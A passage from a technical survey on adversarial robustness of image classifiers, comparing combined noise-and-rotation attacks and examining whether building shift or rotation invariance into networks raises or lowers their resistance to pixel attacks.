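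Tramèr and Boneh wonder why joint training did not produce this trick, and suggest that adversarial training may be limited in some way. One possible reason is that the networks were trained on clean, noisy and moved pictures with the same labels, so nothing in training directly rewarded them for telling the attacks apart.

The trick would be a poor defence in practice. An attacker could fill the corners with a reflection of the picture, and the program would send it to the pixel-trained network, which has very little resistance to rotation. If the attacker instead left the corners black and added noise, the program would send the picture to the RT-trained network, which had 0.0% accuracy under pixel attacks on upright pictures. So a defence can do well against each attack alone and fail completely against a combination.

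The footnote also affects how to read Tramèr and Boneh's conflict theorem (Theorem 2). In the theorem's simplified images, a movement leaves almost no trace that a classifier could use. Real classifiers can use the black corners to avoid the conflict, but those corners come from how the program fills the frame.

### Splitting one budget between noise and movement

In Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack, the attacker uses a share $\beta$ of the permitted movement and a share $1-\beta$ of the permitted noise, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight in TRADES.

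For two pixel attacks on a linear classifier, mixing gains nothing. Such a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and looks at the sign of the total, so half of a pixel attack lowers the score by half as much. If one attack can lower the score by $a$ and another by $b$, the mixture lowers it by at most

$$\beta a + (1-\beta) b \le \max(a, b)$$

Movements do not scale in this way. In the simplified pictures, the spatial attack moves the strong feature to one of $N$ positions, and moving it to the neighbouring position may do as much harm as moving it to the furthest one. The attacker can then do all the damage that movement can do with a small part of the movement budget, and spend nearly all the rest on noise. Theorem 4 uses this to prove that the mixed attack is strictly stronger than the union attack for linear classifiers with $N > 2$, all weights positive, and more weight on the strong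 feature's usual position than on any other.

The proof constructs a picture that survives both attacks but not the mixture. Let $m$ be the most that the pixel attack can take from the classifier's score, and choose a picture with a score of $1.1m$. The pixel attack leaves $0.1m$, so the answer stays correct. The remaining pixel values are chosen so that the worst movement also takes exactly $m$, and so that this movement is a swap with a single other position. The spatial attack therefore leaves $0.1m$ as well. The mixed attack needs only $2/N$ of its budget for the swap, and the score becomes

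$$1.1m - m - \Big(1 - \frac{2}{N}\Big) m = -\Big(0.9 - \frac{2}{N}\Big) m$$

With $N = 49$, that is about $-0.86m$, a clear error.

Trained networks showed the same pattern. To test them, Tramèr and Boneh drew random movements within the reduced limits, ran a pixel attack with the remaining budget on each, and kept the worst result. For the networks trained with "max", accuracy fell as follows:

| Dataset | Attacks | Union | Mixed |
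|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ and RT | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ and RT | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing noise with movement lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.7 points, about three times as much as mixing two kinds of noise. The true drop from noise and movement could be larger, because the search tried random movements rather than the full grid.

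### Full noise on top of full movement

Rowe and colleagues object that splitting the budget between the two attacks needlessly weakens the attacker. A rotated picture looks the same to a person with or without small noise, so they allow each attack its full limit.

They prove that this combined attack defeats every linear classifier in a simplified model similar to Tramèr and Boneh's. The weak numbers again have mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, but the strong number equals the label $y$ with probability $p \geq 1/2$. There are $d$ numbers in all, and $\eta \ge 1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker can swap the strong number into any of $N = d/8$ positions and then change every number by up to $2\eta$.

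A good classifier puts no weight on positions that the strong number can't reach, because noise reverses the weak numbers there. If the reachable positions have unequal weights, the attacker moves the strong number to the position with the smallest weight, which hides it completely if that weight is zero. The best choice is therefore equal weight on all $N$ reachable positions, because moving the strong number then makes no difference.

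The pixel attack defeats that classifier on its own. When the strong number agrees with the label, noise reduces its contribution to $1 - 2\eta$, and each of the other $N-1$ numbers now contributes $-\eta$ on average. The average score in favour of the correct label is

$$1 - 2\eta - (N-1)\eta = 1 - (N+1)\eta$$

Once $(N+1)\eta \ge 1$, the classifier is right at most half of the time. The theorem states that $d \ge 24$ is enough, but the proof contains an arithmetic error in this last step, and the corrected calculation requires $d$ to be at least about 47. The difference doesn't matter for real pictures. On a grid of 32 by 32 numbers with $\eta = 1/32$, shifts of up to 3 pixels reach 49 positions, so $(N+1)\eta = 50/32 \approx 1.6$.

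The theorem is weaker evidence about combining attacks than it seems, because in a nearly identical model, Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh already rules out good accuracy against the two attacks used separately, for any classifier. Combining them may therefore add little difficulty to a task that was already almost hopeless. Rowe and colleagues also note that their result may not hold for deeper networks, and their experiments support this.

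The combined attack in those experiments first searches the grid for the worst movement of each picture, then runs PGD on the moved picture. The next table compares four CIFAR-10 networks with $\beta = 6$. The additive prediction is $A_P + A_S - A_0$, or zero if that is negative. The last two columns give the share of pictures that survive PGD, first among upright pictures that the network classifies correctly, then among pictures that survived the RT attack.

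| Training | Union | Combined, if losses add | Combined, observed | Survive PGD, upright | Survive PGD, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 11.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 67% | 24% |
| Union | 53.7% | 47.4% | 20.4% | 65% | 26% |
| Combined | 42.8% | 29.7% | 23.7% | 54% | 35% |
| All three | 53.5% | 46.4% | 40.2% | 65% | 53% |

The networks trained on the union attack and on all three attacks perform almost equally under PGD, the RT attack and the union attack, but they differ by 20 points under the combined attack. No picture in union training is both moved and noisy, so the network learns to resist noise on upright pictures and loses much of that protection when the picture is moved. Some decline is unavoidable because the attacker starts PGD from the worst of 300 movements, where the network is already closer to misclassifying the picture.

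The additive pattern that Engstrom and colleagues saw in their combined attacks therefore does not always hold. In all three jointly trained networks, the combined attack reduced accuracy by 6 to 27 points more than the sum of the two separate losses. In the pixel-trained network it reduced accuracy by less than the sum, which was larger than the network's clean accuracy and so could not be reached.

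Surprisingly, training on the combined attack alone gave much lower combined accuracy than training on all three attacks. Rowe and colleagues conclude that alternating between attacks helps. Alternating also took less time, about 30 hours of training compared with 47 for combined training and 50 for union training. But they trained only one network per setting, all with the same random seed. When $\beta$ rose from 3 to 6, combined accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.7% for the network trained only on combined attacks, while the networks trained on the union attack and on all three attacks improved, so combined training may be unstable. On MNIST, combined training and training on all three attacks gave similar results, with combined training slightly ahead at two of the three settings of $\beta$.

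The reported accuracies are upper bounds, and some are loose. The search assumes the movement that does the most damage on its own is also the best starting point for adding noise, which may not be true. Replacing PGD with Adaptive AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the network trained on all three attacks from 40.2% to 35.3%. On MNIST, it lowered the union-trained network's accuracy from 70.0% to 44.5%, even though both versions of the union attack had left it above 91%.

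### Attacks with more than two parts

Hsiung and colleagues extend the combination to rotation, pixel noise and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. They apply these one after another and search for the most damaging order and strengths. To find the order, they give each attack a weight for each place in the sequence, adjust the weights by following the loss gradient, and pick the order that best fits the weights. The chosen order raised the success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with a random order. Order can matter for noise and rotation because rotating an image resamples it, which averages neighbouring pixels and blurs any noise already added.

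*CARBEN* (2022), a leaderboard by the same group, lists a CIFAR-10 network that the group trained on such sequences. Its accuracy is 85.4% on clean images, 41.9% under pixel attacks, 70.3% under the colour and rotation attacks, and 21.7% under all of them together. If the losses were additive, the last figure would be 26.9%. The group's ImageNet network has 60.0%, 20.9% and 36.2% on the first three measures. Additive losses would reduce its accuracy under all the attacks together to zero, but the actual figure is 11.7%. As with the networks of Rowe and colleagues, adding the separate losses can underestimate or overestimate the combined loss. Because the attacks include colour changes, we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from rotation.

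Combining the attacks also works when the attacker must use the same flow and noise on every image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* reports success rates of up to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, more than 15% and 19% better than earlier universal attacks. The earlier attacks used noise alone, but they also generated it differently, so the flow may not explain all of the improvement.

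### Why extra damage does not prove independence

Two attacks that reduce the same safety margin can break more images together than either does alone. If each attack keeps its full limit when they are combined, this happens even when both are the same attack. For example, applying a pixel attack twice with a limit of 8/255 each time is the same as applying it once with a limit of 16/255, which breaks many more images.

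Splitting the budget removes this problem, since two half-strength pixel attacks add up to one ordinary pixel attack. But the image in the proof of Theorem 4 shows that extra damage can still have a shared cause. Noise and movement both lower the same score there, and each fails alone only because the score starts slightly higher than the amount either can remove. The mixture succeeds because a small movement lowers the score as much as a large one, which leaves budget for noise to lower it further.

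Combining attacks can also do extra damage when they target separate features. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with two pixel attacks, where an $\ell_1$ attack can erase the strong feature and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can erase the weak ones. A suitable classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union, because one source of information always remains. No classifier can exceed 50% against the mixture, which erases both. Lower accuracy against a mixture than against the union is therefore consistent with either one shared weakness or two separate ones.

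Comparing moved and upright images that have the same score gap would be more informative. If both take the same amount of noise to break, the movement has only reduced the score gap, which noise also reduces. If the moved images take less noise, the movement has also made the network more sensitive to noise. In Rowe and colleagues' union-trained network, noise breaks far more images after a movement than before it, but their figures don't separate these two explanations.

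## Whether invariance to movement helps or harms pixel robustness

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether gaining one kind of robustness caused a loss of the other. Another approach is to build invariance to movement into the network's structure, train it on ordinary images and then test it with pixel attacks. If the two weaknesses were independent, removing the spatial one would leave pixel robustness unchanged. Published experiments differ on whether pixel robustness falls, rises or stays the same.

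### How a network becomes insensitive to movement

A classifier $f$ is invariant to a movement $g$ if moving the picture doesn't change the output, $f(gx) = f(x)$. A layer is equivariant if its output moves along with the picture, $f(gx) = g f(x)$. Most designs stack equivariant layers and then add a layer that discards position.

Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the map of responses. Global average pooling then averages each map over all positions. The responses 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, 5, 0, 0 both average 1.25, so the result no longer depends on where the pattern appears.

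Real networks also shrink their maps between layers, which breaks this symmetry. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, it keeps three zeros, but after a one-pixel shift it keeps three ones. This error, where fine detail turns into a change in overall brightness, is called aliasing. Averaging each value with its neighbour before discarding any gives 0.5 everywhere in both cases. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) similarly uses the picture's frequencies to remove detail too fine for the smaller map, and proves that the resulting layer is equivariant to shifts.

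Group-equivariant networks handle rotations by applying each filter in four orientations, 90° apart. Harmonic networks build their filters from circular wave patterns and can in principle handle any angle.

A training penalty can encourage invariance without any special architecture. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, minimise

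$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in G(x)} L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in G(x)} D\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $G(x)$ contains the permitted movements of $x$, and $D$ measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. TRADES uses the same kind of penalty for pixel changes. During training they approximate the maximum with the worst of ten random movements. Their CIFAR-10 results under the 775-point grid, averaged over five training runs, are as follows.

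| Network | Training | Clean | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Rotated filters | Standard | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary | Random movements | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Rotated filters | Random movements | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary | Random movements and penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary | Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary | Worst of ten and penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |

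Rotated filters alone add only 7 points, much less than training on moved pictures does. The filters guarantee equivariance for quarter turns, but the attack never turns a picture by more than 30°.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, spatial robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. They assume that pictures fall into separate families, each containing the moved versions of one picture, and that the correct label does not vary within a family. The theorem does not carry over to pixel attacks, because pixel balls around different pictures overlap and so do not form separate families. Their experiments did not include pixel attacks. Worst-of-ten training with the penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles, but lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

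### Each design removes a particular spatial weakness

*Alias-Free ViT* makes a vision transformer almost invariant to shifts. Its attention layers multiply pairs of feature maps position by position and sum the products. Shifting the image moves both maps together, so the sums stay the same. The network uses these sums as weights for mixing other maps, which still move with the image. It also filters out detail that would cause aliasing.

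The paper compares this design with an ordinary transformer and with adaptive sampling, which uses the image's content to choose which pixels a layer keeps. The table gives ImageNet accuracy under the worst cyclic shift of up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps, or up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Clean | Whole-pixel steps | Half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
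| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free networks lose at most 1.4% of their clean accuracy, far less than the ordinary ones. Adaptive sampling works perfectly for whole-pixel shifts, but some failures return with half-pixel shifts. The alias-free design also did best when new content entered at the border, but its small version took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary one.

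Gains in robustness to shifts may not extend to other movements. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* added global average pooling at several depths of a VGG-16 network. The average relative loss of accuracy over shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The same modified network was less accurate than the original under rotations of up to 20°. Averaging over positions removes information about where a pattern is, but the filters still respond to patterns at particular angles.

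Neither study attacked pixels. A network can therefore lose nearly all its sensitivity to shifts without anyone knowing what happened to its pixel robustness.

### The case for harm

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, start with a linear classifier that must give the same answer for every cyclic shift of a picture. It multiplies each of the $d$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Averaged over all shifts, its score is

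$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

which depends on the picture only through its total brightness. Uneven weights make the score vary from shift to shift, so some shifts end up closer to the wrong answer. The safest weights are therefore all equal. With weights of total length one, the margin between pictures $x$ and $z$ is

$$\frac{\big|\sum_i x_i - \sum_i z_i\big|}{\sqrt d}$$

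In one example, each class has a single picture, a white dot (1) or a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). A classifier that can use the dot's position has a margin of 2. The shift-invariant linear classifier has a margin of $2/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0625 for a 32 by 32 picture. An attacker can move the white-dot picture to this classifier's decision boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/1024, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

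The formula that Xie and colleagues use for colour changes gives the same loss. Shifted copies of the dot differ in every direction except uniform brightness, so the classifier must ignore 1,023 of the 1,024 dimensions. Only 1/1024 of the dot's energy lies in the remaining dimension, so the gradient must be 32 times as long. Ignoring tiny rotations and shifts removes only three dimensions.

Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling also ends up with this linear boundary. The real convolutional networks they trained on the dots were about as fragile as the theory predicts.

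But invariance itself accounts for little of the loss of robustness. The rule "answer white if the largest and smallest pixel values add up to more than zero" is also invariant to every shift. An attacker has to lower the white dot by 0.5 and another pixel by 0.5 to fool it, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.71. The next table gives the smallest $\ell_2$ change that brings each kind of classifier to its decision boundary on a 32 by 32 picture.

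| Classifier for the dots | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Linear, dot in a known position | 1.00 |
| Linear, correct for shifts of up to 3 pixels | 0.14 |
| Linear, invariant to all cyclic shifts | 0.03 |
| Largest plus smallest value, invariant to all cyclic shifts | 0.71 |

A white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so no shift-invariant classifier can keep both classes more than 0.71 from the decision boundary. Full invariance therefore reduces this distance by at least 29%. The linear classifier loses 97% because it can only add up the brightness of the pixels.

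Singla and colleagues found a case where a shift-invariant convolutional network was more robust than a fully connected one, which has no built-in invariance. In 2,000 dimensions, they built one class from waves with odd frequencies and the other from waves with even frequencies. With 50 examples per class, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.27 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the fully connected one. When they used randomly chosen orthogonal vectors instead of waves, the fully connected network was more robust, with an average distance of 0.11 compared with 0.03 for the convolutional network.

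They attribute the difference to dimension. The shifts of a wave are all combinations of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so they span only two dimensions, while the shifts of a random vector span the whole space. The linear theorem cannot fully explain the wave result, however. Every wave has an average brightness of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes, yet the convolutional network separated them more robustly than the network it was compared with.

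### Less invariant networks on real pictures

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, fully connected networks had about the same clean accuracy as fully shift-invariant ones but were more robust to PGD. Singla and colleagues then varied the amount of invariance within one design, using a network with 1,000 filters, each as large as a whole MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Adding cyclic padding lets the filters slide over the image, and the network averages their responses.

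As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of predictions that survived a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD fell. This is the paper's best evidence on real pictures because the number and size of the filters stayed the same. However, it cannot separate the effect of invariance from that of averaging, since more padding increases both, and averaging caused most of the loss of robustness in the dot example.

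For larger networks, the evidence comes from comparing whole architectures. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, kept the same prediction after 35% of shifts and a sparse fully connected network after 29%, compared with more than 75% for residual networks. The two less consistent networks were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the pixel attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, two vision transformers kept the same prediction across shifts 78% and 84% of the time and were more robust than two residual networks, which did so 87% and 88% of the time.

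These architectures differ in much more than shift invariance, and the differences in consistency on ImageNet are small. The comparisons agree with the theory, but the results could have other causes.

### The case for help

Wang, Uddin and colleagues report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) that rotation-equivariant layers can provide considerable pixel robustness without adversarial training. One design sends the image through an ordinary branch, a branch with filters in four orientations and a branch that processes several image sizes, then combines the results. Another applies such layers in sequence. They also built networks in which every convolution is rotation-equivariant.

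The best of these, with ten layers, had 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 0.01, and 52.4% with a limit of 0.03, just under the usual 8/255. An ordinary network trained against PGD in the same study had 67.0% and 54.0%. Other studies found 0% for standard networks at a limit of about 0.03, so this would be a remarkable gain from architecture alone.

Their theory does not explain it. They use the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an attacker must move a picture by dividing its margin by the largest nearby gradient, and taking the smallest result over the wrong classes:

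$$\min_{j \ne c}\; \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{x'} \|\nabla (f_c - f_j)(x')\|_q}$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $q$ depends on the norm of the attack. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient has the same length for a picture and its rotated copies. The network is then equally robust on all of them, but that robustness could be low. The shift-invariant linear classifier for the dots also has a gradient of the same length everywhere, yet the distance from a picture to the decision boundary still shrinks as the picture grows.

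A second theorem compares changes along the set of rotated pictures with changes at right angles to it. For a network built on quarter turns, that set contains only four pictures. No small change turns one into another, so no small pixel change lies in the directions the theorem protects.

The experiments do not establish whether the networks resist pixel attacks or have masked gradients, meaning that damaging changes exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. Wang and colleagues used PGD and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. They do not give the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of restarts, and they report no results for AutoAttack, gradient-free attacks or attacks transferred from another network.

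Some results suggest that the attack was strong enough. PGD did more damage than FGSM at every limit reported for the ten-layer network, as it should, and it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 12.5% at a limit of 0.10. But their adversarially trained network kept 54.0% accuracy, more than the 47.7% that Kamath and colleagues found for a pixel-trained ResNet18 at 8/255, so the attack may have been weak.

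Results on corrupted pictures are another reason to doubt that equivariance makes a network's response smoother in general. If it did, a design that gains robustness from it on normal pictures should not fall behind the ordinary network when the brightness changes. Among the four designs that mix ordinary and equivariant layers, the one with both rotation and size branches was the most robust on normal CIFAR-10 pictures. On pictures with changes such as blur, fog or altered brightness, however, it averaged 3.0% accuracy at a limit of 0.01, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for the version with only a rotation branch.

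On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 2.5% for the ordinary network, 24.7% with the rotation branch and 21.3% with the size branch. Part of the gain may come from smoothing rather than symmetry. Resizing a picture can smooth out fine noise, which could help even if the network does not treat objects of different sizes consistently. Wang and colleagues did not run a rotation attack, so it is unclear how much spatial robustness their designs gained.

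### Both attacks on the same networks

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested both kinds of attack much earlier. They limited rotations to 10° and shifts to 3 pixels, and also ran the flow attack of Xiao and colleagues. The table gives the average share of attacks that fooled each network, counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

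| Dataset and network | Rotations | Shifts | Both | Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, rotated filters | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, harmonic | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated filters | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% | Not tested |
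| ImageNet, rotating filters | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% | Not tested |

Even among spatial attacks, greater robustness to one kind does not reliably come with greater robustness to another. Rotated filters usually helped against rotations, but on CIFAR-10 they made almost no difference to robustness against flows. The harmonic network did worse than the ordinary one against rotations on MNIST, even though its design covers every angle, but it did better against flows.

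Dumont and colleagues' CIFAR-10 fooling rates for rotations and shifts look too high. Engstrom and colleagues' standard network kept 81% of its clean accuracy after a random rotation of up to 30°, while 78% of much smaller rotations fooled Dumont and colleagues' network. Dumont and colleagues also found that their ordinary network still classified each bird picture correctly after more than 80% of the combined movements, and concluded that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. Their program may instead have processed moved pictures differently from unmoved ones, and the network then called most of them birds.

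Dumont and colleagues used FGSM and DeepFool for the pixel attacks. Both attacks fooled almost every network completely, and the team concluded that equivariance brought "no significant added robustness". This is weak evidence that pixel robustness stayed the same, because DeepFool has no size limit and should succeed against nearly any undefended network. The size of the changes DeepFool found could have shown whether rotated filters made the attack easier or harder, but the team reports only that the attacks succeeded.

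### When one repair can help against both attacks

Anti-aliasing gives a clearer reason to expect that one change can improve both spatial and pixel robustness. Suppose an attacker adds alternating noise of +0.03 and −0.03 to a row of pixels. A layer that keeps every second value turns this into a uniform change of +0.03, which later layers may treat as a real difference in brightness. Averaging neighbouring values before that layer cancels the noise. The averaging also corrects the layer's sensitivity to a one-pixel shift.

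An attacker can get around an anti-aliasing filter by using coarser noise, so the filter alone is unlikely to be a sufficient defence. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) combines anti-aliasing with adversarial training based on FGSM, a single-step attack, and reports substantially better pixel robustness. The combination also prevents catastrophic overfitting, where a network learns to resist the single-step attack but becomes vulnerable to stronger ones. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites earlier measurements in which adversarially robust networks had less aliasing than others. Adversarial training against pixel attacks may therefore reduce the aliasing that makes networks sensitive to small shifts.

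Building invariance to movement into a network can raise or lower its pixel robustness. It lowers robustness when it forces the network to discard information that separates the classes, as happens with the averaged dots, and it can raise robustness when the same flaw amplifies both noise and movement. For rotations, neither the large gain Wang and colleagues report nor the lack of change in Dumont and colleagues' tests is reliable enough to settle the question. A better test would train networks that differ only in their filters or pooling, then attack each with a full grid of movements and with AutoAttack at several pixel limits, including some small enough that a standard network still classifies some images correctly.
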